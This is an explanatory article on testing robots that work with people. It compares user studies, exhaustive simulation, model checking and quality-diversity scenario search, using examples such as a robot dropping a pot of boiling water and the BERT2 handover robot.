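# Stress-testing human-robot interaction in simulation: user studies, exhaustive simulation and targeted scenario search

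## What has to be tested when a robot works with people

Human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics concerned with robots that work beside people or under their guidance, such as an arm that shares a workbench with a packer or a wheelchair that corrects its rider's steering. These robots are harder to test than robots that work alone, because much of what happens depends on a person the designers do not control and have probably never met. Stress-testing means searching for the combinations of place and behaviour in which the person and the robot fail together. Much of this work is done in simulators, where failures can't hurt anyone.

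*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a robot arm that helps a person steam vegetables. When the vegetables are done, the person empties the boiling water into the nearby sink and the robot puts the pot back on the stove. The designers run a user study with several participants, and the robot and the participant do the job well every time. The robot then goes to a home where the stove is far from the sink. There, the person gets distracted and forgets to empty the pot. The robot, which has no information about the water, picks up the full pot, stretches towards the stove, reaches the torque limits of its joints and drops the pot.

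The story is invented, but the mechanics are ordinary. The load on the arm's shoulder joint is roughly the weight of the pot times its horizontal distance from the joint. Nikolaidis gives no figures, but plausible ones are a pot that weighs 1 kg empty and 4 kg with three litres of water in it, a near stove that needs a reach of 30 cm, and a far one that needs 70 cm. Ignoring the arm's own weight, the empty pot loads the joint with about 3 newton-metres at the near stove and 7 at the far one, and the full pot with about 12 and 27. A joint rated for 20 newton-metres can therefore handle every case except the full pot at the far stove. Because the drop requires both a forgetful cook and a distant stove, testers have to vary the cook and the kitchen together. They would miss it if they watched a hundred people in the laboratory kitchen or tried a hundred kitchens with one careful cook.

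### The parts of a test

A *scenario* is one complete test situation, made up of an environment and the behavior of the person in it. The kitchen with the far stove and a cook who forgets the water is one scenario, and the same kitchen with an attentive cook is another. *Scenario parameters* are the numbers that specify a scenario. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) splits them into human parameters, θ, and environment parameters, φ, so a scenario is the pair (θ, φ). In the kitchen example, φ holds the positions of the sink, stove and pot, and θ holds the simulated cook's settings, such as the probability of skipping a step.

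The *robot policy* is the fixed program or trained model under test, which turns the robot's observations into actions. In the kitchen, it makes the arm lift the pot once the cook has finished with it. The *human model* is the program that produces the simulated person's actions, and it can be crude. Fontaine and Nikolaidis simulate a joystick user by drawing a straight line from the robot's gripper to the object the user wants, placing five waypoints along it and pushing each waypoint sideways by up to 5 cm. Their θ consists of those five displacements. A simulated cook would need at least one more setting, to represent forgetting.

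A *rollout* is one simulated run of a scenario, from its start until it finishes or reaches the time limit. If the human model or the robot policy involves chance, a single scenario needs several rollouts. For example, if a simulated cook forgets to empty the water from a pot one time in ten, a tester who runs the scenario once will probably see a success.

The tester computes two kinds of number from the rollouts. The *objective*, f, is the score that a search maximises. In failure search, f measures how badly the person and robot perform. Nikolaidis uses the negative of task performance, so the dropped pot has a high f. A *measure*, m, is a property along which the tester wants scenarios to vary, whether or not it relates to success. Nikolaidis picks two for the pot: how rational the cook's behaviour looked (m₁) and the distance between the pot and the stove (m₂). The drop has a low m₁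 and a high m₂. Measures help a tester find out things that a single worst case would not reveal, such as how noisy a person's inputs can become, or how close together two objects can be, before the robot fails. Quality diversity algorithms, the main family of search methods in this field, keep the worst scenario found for each combination of measure values in a grid called an archive.

### Shared autonomy and the noisily rational person

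Several published experiments replace the kitchen with a simpler task. In *shared autonomy*, a person steers the robot while the robot infers the person's goal and helps to reach it. Typically, a robot arm faces a table with two or three bottles on it, and a user steers the arm with a joystick to grasp one of them. The robot is given the bottles' positions but not which bottle the user wants. It estimates the probability that each bottle is the goal, updates these probabilities with every joystick movement, and adds its own motion towards the more likely goals.

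To make the update, the robot needs some prediction of what a person who wanted the left-hand bottle would do with the joystick. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model. In the form that Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, give it, the probability of an action u is

$$P(u) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(u')}},$$

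where Q(u) is the modelled value of the action, higher being better, and β is a number from zero upwards called the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks actions at random. As β grows the person picks the best action more and more reliably. Some papers put a minus sign in the exponent. That is correct when Q stands for a cost, which is how *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) writes the model. Fontaine and Nikolaidis print the minus sign in front of a value, which read literally would have the user steer away from the bottle, though their description of low and high β is the standard one.

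For example, suppose a gripper is midway between two bottles, each 20 cm away, and each push of the joystick moves it 5 cm to the left or right. The value of a push is minus the total distance to the bottle by that route, in metres. For a user who wants the left bottle, the route is 20 cm if the first push is to the left and 30 cm if it is to the right. The model gives the left push a probability of 0.73 with β = 10 and 0.99 with β = 50. If the robot starts from even odds and assumes β = 10, one push to the left raises the probability that the user wants the left bottle to 0.73, and a second raises it to 0.88. If the robot assumes β = 50, one push raises it to 0.99, so a single slip of the user's hand would make the robot almost certain of the wrong bottle. With β = 0, the probability stays at 0.5 however many times the user pushes.

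Fisac and colleagues prefer to read β as the robot's confidence in its own model, so a low β does not have to mean that the person is foolish. In one of their simulations, a person walking to a known destination swerves around a coffee spill that is missing from the robot's model. The person is behaving sensibly, but the motion fits the model badly, so the estimate of β falls. Similarly, a cook who forgot the water and a cook who kept it for soup could look equally irrational to a robot that models cooks as emptying their pots.

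Researchers use the model in several ways. Robots use it to infer goals, and recent work such as *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) still uses it to predict how people near a robot will move. The model can also control the simulated person. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) does this in a task where a person labels packages while a robot arm stamps them. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis generate inputs, they use the model only as a measure. They produce the joystick movements with the waypoints described above, then estimate which β would best explain them. If the robot and the simulated person use the same formula, the robot's assumption about people is true by construction in the simulation, but it is not guaranteed to hold in a real home.

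### Two ways of turning a guess into help

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) introduced one method. It treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for planning when a relevant fact is hidden, which here is the user's goal. Solving this exactly would take too long for a robot that must react in real time, so the method uses an approximation. For each possible goal, the robot calculates the total penalty for taking an action and then finishing the task, as if that goal were the true one. It weights these penalties by the current probabilities of the goals and takes the action with the lowest weighted sum. The method is called "hindsight" optimization because it assumes that the goal will become known immediately after the present step. As a result, the robot never moves merely to find out what the user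 wants. In the implementation that Bhatt and colleagues test, the resulting motion is a weighted average of the best paths to each goal. If the left bottle has a probability of 0.73 and the right 0.27, and they lie in opposite directions, the robot moves left at a little under half speed, so it can begin to help before it is sure of the goal. In the public code that Fontaine and Nikolaidis examined, the final velocity is the sum of this assistance and a second term that follows the joystick directly.

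Linear policy blending is simpler. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa have the robot predict the most likely goal and plan its own next movement P towards it. The robot then combines P with the user's input U as (1 − α)U + αP, where α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how confident the robot is in its prediction. Confidence can be the probability of the predicted goal, or a number that rises as the gripper gets closer to it. "Timid" assistance keeps α small even when the robot is confident, and "aggressive" assistance makes it large even when the robot is unsure. Fontaine and Nikolaidis describe an aggressive version that gives the robot full control once confidence reaches 0.4, and a timid version that leaves the user alone up to that point and then raises α steadily, to 0.6 at a confidence of 0.8. Trautman reports in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic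 Environments* (2015) that builders of assistive wheelchairs have widely adopted linear blending. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) still uses it, with α capped at 0.8 so that the person always keeps some control. Blending and hindsight optimisation can respond quite differently to the same clumsy push, because blending makes the joystick movement part of the command, while hindsight optimisation uses it first of all as evidence about the goal.

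### Failure, delay and harm

A robot can fail by not completing its task, by taking too long, or by hurting someone. Fontaine and Nikolaidis use time to completion as their objective and stop each run of the bottle task after ten seconds. Taking eight seconds instead of four is a delay, while any run that reaches the limit counts as a task failure, although some of these runs might have succeeded with slightly more time. Bhatt and colleagues also score completion time. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, test neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot actions. Their objective is the share of runs in which the robot does not complete its task. Their scenarios vary object positions, lighting, colours and the camera, but include no simulated person.

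None of these objectives measures physical harm. A pot of cold water dropped on the floor would score as badly as a pot of boiling water dropped on a foot. A robot that brushed the cook's arm but put the pot on the stove in good time would score well. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared blending with hindsight optimisation around an obstacle, the objective was time, and a run ended when the robot either reached the goal or hit the obstacle. A collision after three seconds therefore counted as a less serious failure than a safe arrival after eight. They still kept separate records for runs with and without contact, because one of their measures was whether the robot collided. They also note that the objective could be another quantity, such as the robot's smallest distance to an obstacle. But distance is only a stand-in for injury, which depends on speed, force, heat and which part of the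 body the robot touches.

### Three ways of looking

In a user study, real people work with the real robot, and researchers record what happens. In exhaustive simulation, a human model replaces the people, and the goal is to run every possible scenario. Targeted scenario search also uses a simulator, but an algorithm picks the next scenarios from the results of earlier ones to find failures.

Nikolaidis argues that tests with actual users can cover only a limited number of environments and behaviours, and that exhaustive simulation is "computationally prohibitive". This creates a "critical need" for methods that generate revealing scenarios, which must be hard to find yet possible in the real world. Fontaine (2022), in *Towards Automating the Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, describes user studies as the field's de facto method of evaluation but argues that relying on them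 alone will soon become infeasible, because the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with scenario complexity.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis warn that drawing simulated people at random from a human model shows how the system behaves on average but will probably miss rare failures. They also warn that searching for the single worst case tends to return one that is easy to find but unlikely to happen, such as a user who holds the joystick in the wrong direction throughout.

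This framing comes from researchers who build search tools, most of them in one group at the University of Southern California, and it makes targeted search look like the natural answer to the faults of user studies and exhaustive simulation. The pot example shows that a user study can miss a failure, but not that a search would have found it. The search would need a simulated cook who can forget the water, and someone would have to think of including that in the model. No one in the group proposes giving up trials with people. Bhatt and colleagues call user studies essential for understanding how people will interact with a robot, and offer generated scenarios as a complement to them.

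## The case for testing with real people, and how much it can cover

A simulated person can only do what someone has written into the human model, and modelers learn much of what to include by watching users. Fontaine and Nikolaidis made their simulated joystick user push harder the further the gripper was from its next waypoint, because users in their pilot trials had pushed hard to correct the robot and eased off once it took over. They call experiments with people "fundamental", partly because participants do things nobody predicted.

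Some of what people do would be hard to model. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a robot arm that feeds people who need help to eat. The researchers took it to the home of a man with quadriplegia, a co-author of the paper, who ate ten meals with it over five days. When reflections on his forehead made the robot detect faces that weren't there, he had a caregiver put a cap on him. In some lighting he didn't trust the face detection near his eyes, so he steered the fork himself, which took a tiring series of commands. He then worked out a new resting position for the arm, from which he could bring the fork to his mouth by turning a single joint with one button press. The researchers had not anticipated some of the situations he solved. A simulated user who kept pressing the same button would have found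 neither solution, and the simulation would have recorded failures that a real user avoids.

People can also report how an interaction felt. In trials of the same robot on a university campus, the median time per bite ranged from one minute to almost two and a half minutes, depending on the user, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. A search that used completion time as its objective would score these meals poorly, yet the participants rated the robot above their caregivers for independence and control. The man who used it at home called the experience "weirdly empowering", although he estimated that eating this way took him three times as long.

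In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, a review of 121 studies, Sárosi (2025) counts trust and perceived safety among the factors that affect safety. This seems right even if safety only means avoiding injury, since a nervous user may pull a hand away or override the robot at the wrong moment. But feeling safe is weak evidence of being safe. Four of the five campus participants were confident that they would remain safe with the feeding robot, though each had eaten only one meal with it.

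### Who takes part, and for how long

*Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), a study of how people respond when one robot presents separate identities, is fairly typical in its logistics. The researchers recruited 45 people with fliers on their campus and paid each a 15-dollar gift card for a session of about an hour. They kept the data from 36 people, whose average age was under 23. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) had 32 participants, also for about an hour each.

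Reviews of the field give similar numbers. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviewed 827 studies from the field's main conference between 2006 and 2022. Studies had a median of 17 men and 15 women. Most did not report where they took place, but of the 272 locations the reviewers could identify, 203 were in Western countries, including 112 in the United States. Only 270 studies gave clear information about education, and 239 of those reported highly educated participants. *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (2026) covers only social robotics research that uses virtual or augmented reality, with similar results. Most participants were university students, and the review recorded the location as a university laboratory 653 times, a public space 76 times and a school 73 times.

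These samples are small even for the questions the researchers are asking. Most experiments compare averages, for example to test whether people trust a robot with a face more than one without. An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and the usual target is 80%. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, calculate that reaching 80% for a medium-sized difference between two groups takes 64 people in each. With 30 in each, the power falls to a little under 50%. They found a power calculation in five of 68 experimental papers from two conferences. *Crisis Ahead?*, an overview of meta-analyses in the field, lists median sample sizes between 21 and 37. It also describes a team that distrusted its own 42-person experiment, repeated it with 140, 200 and 396 people, and failed to reproduce most of the original results.

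Larger samples would help with that problem but do little for stress-testing. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* used 32 participants, rounded up from the 27 or 28 that its power analysis called for. That is a sensible number for comparing the robot's ways of responding, but the analysis doesn't estimate how many people it would take to see a rare failure.

Good experimental practice can make failures harder to find. *Meet My Sidekick!* excluded nine people from its final sample because they had either made errors in the surveys or encountered an unplanned robot failure. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of robot identities, but a stress-tester would want to know what happened in those sessions. Experimenters also deliberately keep the surroundings constant, so many laboratory studies use only one environment. Nanavati and colleagues point out that earlier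 research on robot feeding restricted the positions and types of food, or the number of bites per user, to isolate the component under study.

### What happens after the first visit

People often use a device more, or differently, because it is new. Researchers call this the novelty effect, and an hour-long laboratory session ends before it wears off. Wilson, Robb and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Coffees*, put a talking robot barista in the bistro of an English housing complex for people over 50. Over five weeks it served 44 free coffees to 32 people, 23 of whom used it only once. A member of the bistro staff called it a "shiny new toy in the corner". At lunchtime, noise made it hard for the robot and the residents to hear each other. One person got no coffee because they took their cup away too early, and the coffee machine broke down in the second week. A questionnaire on the first day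 would have recorded people's curiosity but missed most of the other findings.

In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), families used a home robot less as the novelty wore off, but they kept up the core activities longer than the jokes and dances. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind users of a navigation robot through three sessions in three weeks, and notes that very few studies of assistive robots have tracked their users over time. For stress-testing, the worry is that users also pay less attention as the novelty fades. The cook who forgets to empty the pot has probably been using the robot for a while. This is conjecture, and inattention is much harder to log than use.

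Two recent home deployments show more of what laboratory studies miss. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) placed a small tabletop robot in the homes of nine people with dementia for a week each. It ran half-hour sessions of cognitive stimulation, a therapy built around pictures, sayings and memories. The team had already tried the system in 30-minute sessions with care professionals and people with dementia, and revised it afterwards. At home, the nine participants completed 31 sessions, about half the number planned. Akinrintoyo and Salomons attribute ten missed sessions to an absent caregiver, eight to technical trouble such as lost power or a bad internet connection, seven to loss of interest, six to the interface and six to other plans. One woman could not make the swipe that unlocked the tablet. One man unplugged the system, and another participant preferred to spend time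 with her visiting grandchildren. None of these problems was dangerous, and most had little to do with how well the robot ran a session, but they determined whether it was useful.

The feeding robot's five days at home allow a closer comparison, because the man who hosted it had also used it in a campus cafeteria. On campus, the robot stopped where the user could eat the bite 94% of the time for one participant and every time for the others. In his home, it managed at least 80% of these transfers on its own at only six meals out of ten. Some of the difference arose because he chose to steer the robot, an option the researchers had not introduced on campus. Conditions in the house explain much of the rest. He ate in bed on some days and in his wheelchair on others, the bed's tilt and height varied, and windows, lamps and white surfaces produced backlight and shadows. A mouth-operated joystick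 and a laptop left the arm so little room that he compared its movements to "threading a needle". *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025), which describes another meal-assistance robot, lists further sources of variety, including drinking, mouth wiping, company and television.

Small home studies are good at finding problems like these because the problems are common. If something goes wrong in one home out of five, a study of nine homes has an 87% chance of including at least one where it does. Such studies are much worse at measuring how often a robot fails. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a delivery robot that Schulze and colleagues tested in an elderly-care facility and a university office building. The robot completed 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80.0% of 40 at the other. With so few runs, a gap of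 that size could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence that the second site was harder.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose a robot fails once in 1,000 interactions, and that every interaction is an independent draw. The chance that n trials include at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n,$$

where p is the failure rate. Thirty people who do ten trials each produce 300 trials. With p = 0.001, the chance of seeing the failure is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Roughly three such studies out of four would finish without a single failure. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 trials, which means 300 people at ten trials each.

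If a robot fails in one of every 1,000 interactions, a household that has 20 interactions a day, or 7,300 a year, should expect about seven failures a year. That may be tolerable if the robot knocks over a bottle, but not if it drops a pot of boiling water.

The same formula shows how much a clean record is worth. Suppose n trials produce no failures. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so

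$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the bound is 1%, which still allows 73 failures a year in that household. After 32 clean trials, one for each participant in a typical study, it is about 9%.

All this assumes that the trials are independent, and ten trials by one person aren't. People have habits, and someone who doesn't push the joystick sideways on the first trial probably won't on the tenth. Suppose that one person in 100 has a habit that makes the robot fail in a tenth of interactions, and that the robot never fails with anyone else. The overall failure rate is still one in 1,000. If 300 people do one trial each, the chance of seeing a failure is still 26%. If 30 people do ten each, it drops to 18%, because the study will probably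 include nobody with the habit. Those 300 trials are only as likely to reveal a failure as about 196 independent ones. If the robot instead always fails with one person in 1,000 and never with anyone else, 30 people have a 3% chance of revealing the problem, however many times each of them repeats the task.

*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) shows how lopsided real trial counts can be. Nine able-bodied participants performed 60 feedings each, and the first author performed 428. That makes 968 feedings but only ten people, one of whom worked on the robot. If a troublesome habit is missing from ten randomly chosen people, as many as 26% of the population could still have it. (For numbers this small the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better than 3/n.)

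The same is true of rooms, since 300 trials in one laboratory kitchen still test only one kitchen. If failure depends on the layout, a clean record in a single randomly chosen kitchen is compatible with failure in up to 95% of kitchens. A laboratory kitchen isn't randomly chosen either, because its designers probably arranged it to fit the robot.

### Why researchers cannot simply provoke the failure

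Instead of waiting for a rare failure, researchers could create the conditions they think cause it. If they suspect that the robot will drop the pot when the cook is forgetful and the stove is far away, they could move the stove, distract the cook and watch. This might be acceptable with cold water and a barrier, but it plainly isn't with boiling water. Waiting for the accident to happen by itself is no better. If the probability of failure in each trial is p, a study needs about 3/p trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If each failure burns someone, that many trials would burn three people on average.

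Consent does not remove the difficulty, because participants are entitled to a warning about the robot. A person who expects it to misbehave may be more careful than one who doesn't, which would make the test less like a home. *Exploring Immersive Social-Physical Interaction with Virtual Characters through Coordinated Robotic Encountered-Type Contact* (2025) gives an example of such a warning. A concealed robot touched people immersed in a virtual scene, and the researchers told everyone beforehand that the robot was there and might touch them, and that they could leave at any time. Bartlett and colleagues add that an underpowered study can itself be an ethical concern, because people give at least their time to something that may yield little insight. A study that exposes thirty people to a small physical risk to look for a one-in-a-thousand failure raises this concern.

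Safety measures protect participants but also hide some failures. Nanavati and colleagues programmed the feeding arm to abort if it met more than one newton of force, roughly the weight of a small apple, while approaching the face. They also gave the user an emergency stop button and had a researcher monitor the software. These precautions were appropriate, but when the arm aborts a movement, researchers can't see what it would have done next.

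Researchers can study harmless substitutes. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) used videos in which a robot pushes a bottle instead of grasping it, freezes halfway, or puts a stapler in the bin. Videos like these let researchers measure how failures affect trust, but not what people do with their hands when the robot arm next to them malfunctions. Virtual reality is closer to the real situation, and researchers have used it to study a robot that scratches itches, but it is uncertain whether people behave the same way in it. *Crisis Ahead?* describes an experiment with a real robot whose result was not reproduced when the experiment was repeated in virtual reality, though the repeat had 38 participants and could easily have missed a real effect.

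Bhatt and colleagues wanted to confirm failures that their search had found in simulation. They judged that a study that let people use the robot freely would need "a very large number of subjects" and precautions against unexpected robot motion, so they had a user copy the simulated person's movements instead. This method can show that a failure is physically possible, but not that anyone would behave that way unprompted.

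### Better samples, staged release and monitoring

Defenders of user studies can fairly reply that this arithmetic assumes blind sampling, whereas researchers can choose whom to recruit. If the habit that one person in 100 has is found in one in five people with a hand tremor, then recruiting 30 participants with tremors, at ten trials each, raises the chance of seeing the failure from 18% to 98%. But someone must first suspect that tremor matters, and a sample chosen this way is a poor guide to how often the robot would fail among people in general. Laboratories can also pool their efforts. *Crisis Ahead?* describes an experiment that three teams ran in Germany, the United States and Mexico, with 47, 51 and 72 participants, although two of the teams lost the data for one of the hypotheses.

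Users can also describe failures before any trial. Nanavati and colleagues listed likely disruptions with another co-author, who needed help to eat and died before the home deployment. The user might cough, get pulled into a conversation, take half a bite or press the wrong button. Food might fall off the fork, or noise might stop the voice control from working. A roboticist with a simulator might think of some of these, but this man knew from daily experience what interrupts a meal. His contribution didn't depend on sample size, so it is perhaps the best answer to the criticism that work with users covers too little.

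Developers can test a robot in a wider range of places by releasing it in stages, moving it from the laboratory to a semi-controlled setting and then to a few homes, and fixing what breaks at each step. Nanavati and colleagues patched their system between campus trials, and one patch made the robot 66% faster. Competitions can serve as another step. At a contest of household tasks in August 2026, some machines scratched a wardrobe and a washing machine and others pulled off door handles, according to 辰聪 (2026) in *机器人进家门？*, a Chinese column on home robots. The machines look far gentler in demonstration videos. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) followed a four-legged assistance robot from a competition into a home, where its operator needed some practice with the objects before most tasks.

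Monitoring robots after release can cover more interactions than any laboratory study. A hundred homes with 20 interactions each per day produce 2,000 interactions daily, so a one-in-a-thousand failure would occur about twice a day. Ten homes produce 6,000 interactions in a month. If those interactions were independent and none failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 2,000, though ten homes would still be a small sample of homes. Methods that combine real trials with simulated ones may extract more information from such data.

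However, the logs have to capture the failures. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends recording docking success, false speech activations and alert rates, which a robot can log by itself. But a robot that hands over the wrong bottle without detecting the error will log a success. Video would help, but Akinrintoyo and Salomons chose not to record any in order to protect participants' privacy. Wilson and colleagues identified users by loyalty cards, which residents lost or lent to each other, and obtained only seven exit interviews. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) adds that robots in long deployments must cope with unfamiliar networks, recover from faults with little supervision and be easy to repair or replace.

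Monitoring also moves the risk from volunteers to customers. This hardly matters for false speech activations, because a developer can count them after release and send out an update. With the pot of boiling water, however, the developer would first learn of the problem when someone was injured.

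## The case for covering every scenario in simulation, and what it costs

A simulated pot of boiling water can fall any number of times without hurting anyone. If each fall takes only computer time, a tester could in principle run every kitchen and cook instead of guessing which ones matter. A program that tries every stove position with every setting of the simulated cook will test the distant stove with the forgetful cook, even if no one suspected a problem there. It also records where the robot succeeds, so the tester gets a map of safe and unsafe conditions rather than a few accidents.

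### Grids, random samples and model checking

People use "exhaustive" for three different methods. One is a grid, which takes several values of each scenario parameter and runs every combination. It doesn't test anything between those values, so a robot that fails only when two bottles stand within a centimetre of the same line could pass a grid whose points are 3 cm apart.

Monte Carlo testing draws scenarios at random from a probability distribution. If that distribution matches the kitchens and cooks the robot will meet, and the simulator is accurate, the share of rollouts that fail is an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate. With a true rate p and n independent rollouts, the typical error (the standard error) is

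$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For p = 1% and n = 10,000 this is about 0.1 percentage points, so the estimate will usually land between 0.8% and 1.2%. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters. Suppose that one kitchen in ten has a distant stove and that the cook forgets the water at one meal in ten, independently. One random scenario in 100 then contains the accident, whether the simulator varies two parameters or two hundred. A full grid, however, needs more simulations with every added parameter, including those unrelated to the failure.

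Model checking replaces the simulator with a finite model, a list of states and the permitted steps between them. A program follows every path through the model and either confirms that a rule holds on all of them or returns a path that breaks it. Probabilistic model checkers calculate how likely an outcome is. Model checking is the only one of the three methods that can prove anything, but the proof applies only to the model. Grid and random sampling can use a detailed simulator and the robot's real control code, while a finite model has to leave out most of the physics.

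### Coverage-driven verification of a handover

Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Coverage-Driven Verification*, borrowed a method from microchip design that combines model checking with simulation. Engineers make checklists of what the tests should reach, measure how much of each list the tests cover, and write new tests for the gaps.

The robot was BERT2, a humanoid torso that hands an object to a person. The person gives a voice command, and the robot picks up the object and holds it out. After a second command, the robot checks whether the person is looking at the object, has a hand near it and is pulling on it. It should let go only if all three readings are positive. The simulated person was a floating head and hand, but the robot ran its actual control code, about 200 statements of Python.

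To generate tests, the team described the interaction as six automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with timings attached. They then used a model checker to find a path to a chosen state, such as one in which all three readings are positive and the robot has released the object. They deleted the robot's own steps from the path, which left a script for the person: give the command, wait two seconds, give the second command, look at the object. A program filled in the physical details at random within set ranges, such as a head angle between 15 and 40 degrees. During each simulation, monitors checked the robot's behaviour against the requirements.

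For comparison, the team generated 100 tests by stringing human actions together at random and another 100 that forced the person to start the handover properly. None of these 200 tests reached the code that releases the object. Four tests derived from the model reached it and triggered the monitors for all five requirements. But a few of the random tests exposed a case the team had not planned for, in which the person started the robot so late that the simulation ended before a monitor could return a result.

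In *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015), Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues added speed limits and another checklist, which had 33 combinations of eleven kinds of human behaviour and three robot outcomes. Thirteen of these combinations should be impossible if the code is correct. One hundred random tests reached only seven of the other 20, because in 66 of them the person never gave both commands. Adding 340 tests derived from the model covered all 20, and none of the 13 forbidden combinations occurred.

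The robot broke its 250 mm/s speed limit in every test. In one of the four tests derived from the model, it hit the person while moving above that limit, which no random test had shown. However, only the random tests caught the robot breaking another rule, that it must not close its gripper when the person's hand is within 5 cm. The four model-based tests checked this rule four times and the robot passed each time, while the 100 unconstrained random tests checked it 46 times and the robot failed twice. Full coverage of a checklist means that the tests reached every item at least once, but each item stands for a great many positions, speeds and timings.

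### A complete search of an incomplete model

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, tested the BERT2 handover by model checking, in simulation and with real people. Their formal model assumed an attentive person and sensors that were right 95% of the time. The robot could keep checking its sensors until it ran out of time, so occasional errors hardly mattered, and the model checker calculated a success rate of 99.9995%. In simulation, 80 out of 100 handovers succeeded. The object sometimes slipped from the robot's hand, a possibility the formal model did not include. Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each with the real robot, and 88 of the 100 handovers succeeded.

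After the team corrected both models with the measured failure rates, the model checker gave a success rate of 88.0% and 500 new simulations gave 87.8%. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the measured rates largely determined both results. In the corrected model, a handover succeeds if the pressure sensor works (92.9%), the location sensor works (96.9%), the grip holds (98%) and the motion planner doesn't crash (99.8%). Multiplying these four probabilities gives the model checker's 88.0%. The team had also tuned the simulator, partly by trial and error, to match the individual failure rates seen with volunteers. The early disagreements were more useful because they revealed that the object could slip.

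The robot's control code also crashed in one of the 500 simulations, when the motion planner failed to respond in time. If the true rate is one in 500, the 100 trials with volunteers had only an 18% chance of including such a crash. Webster and colleagues note that the crash might come from the load on the computer running the simulation and never happen on the real robot.

Model checking was fast. The final model had 15,623 states, and a laptop needed two minutes or less to build it and check any one property. But the model contained no distances or speeds, so the team could not state the rules that most directly prevent injuries, which were about closing the hand near a person and moving slowly within 10 cm of one. Adding distances and speeds would have multiplied the states, and the team had already limited the model's clock to steps of a tenth of a second to keep the number manageable.

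### The price of a complete grid

The joystick task that Fontaine and Nikolaidis studied is about as small as a physical interaction gets. With two bottles on the table, it has nine scenario parameters: two coordinates for each bottle and five sideways deviations in the path the user steers. Testing every combination of ten values per parameter would take a billion scenarios.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis ran 10,000 scenarios in about 20 minutes, using 100 threads on a 64-core processor. Each scenario took 12 seconds of one thread's time, which is roughly real time for a task with a ten-second limit. At this rate, the billion scenarios in a grid with ten values per parameter would take 3.8 years. That grid is also coarse, with gaps of 2 to 3 cm between bottle positions. A grid with twenty values per parameter has 512 billion scenarios and would take more than 1,900 years.

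Covering every scenario is even harder if the person can choose a new action at every moment. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, simulated a worker in an industrial robot cell who chooses among 30 combinations of walking and bending every fifth of a second. Eight consecutive choices cover only 1.6 seconds but allow 656 billion sequences. They conclude that brute force and Monte Carlo methods are often not viable for finding hazards.

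Their own results support the first half of that claim better than the second. They planted three safety flaws in the cell, such as a missing piece of fence, and ran ten random searches for each flaw, with up to 200 sequences per search. The searches found the three hazards in three, three and eight runs out of ten. Three successes in ten suggest that about one random sequence in 560 was dangerous, so about 1,700 sequences would give a 95% chance of finding the hazard. A guided search needed far fewer, but running 1,700 short simulations is not prohibitive.

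### What faster simulators change

Simulators have become much faster since the joystick experiment behind the 3.8-year figure. Those that run on graphics processors can advance thousands of copies of a scene at once. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them on a single desktop graphics card. Six could simulate the robot arm used in the test, at speeds between 135,000 and 11.1 million physics steps per second, summed over all copies. Each step covered a hundredth of a second, so a ten-second rollout takes 1,000 steps. The fastest simulator, Genesis, could finish about 11,000 rollouts per second, more than 1,300 times the rate of the joystick experiment. At that speed, the billion-scenario grid would take 25 hours, and the finer grid of 512 billion about a year and a half.

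The old objection to a coarse grid no longer holds for this task if someone rewrites it for a graphics processor and it runs at roughly the benchmark speed. But each new parameter with ten values multiplies the work by ten, so a thousandfold speedup allows only three more such parameters.

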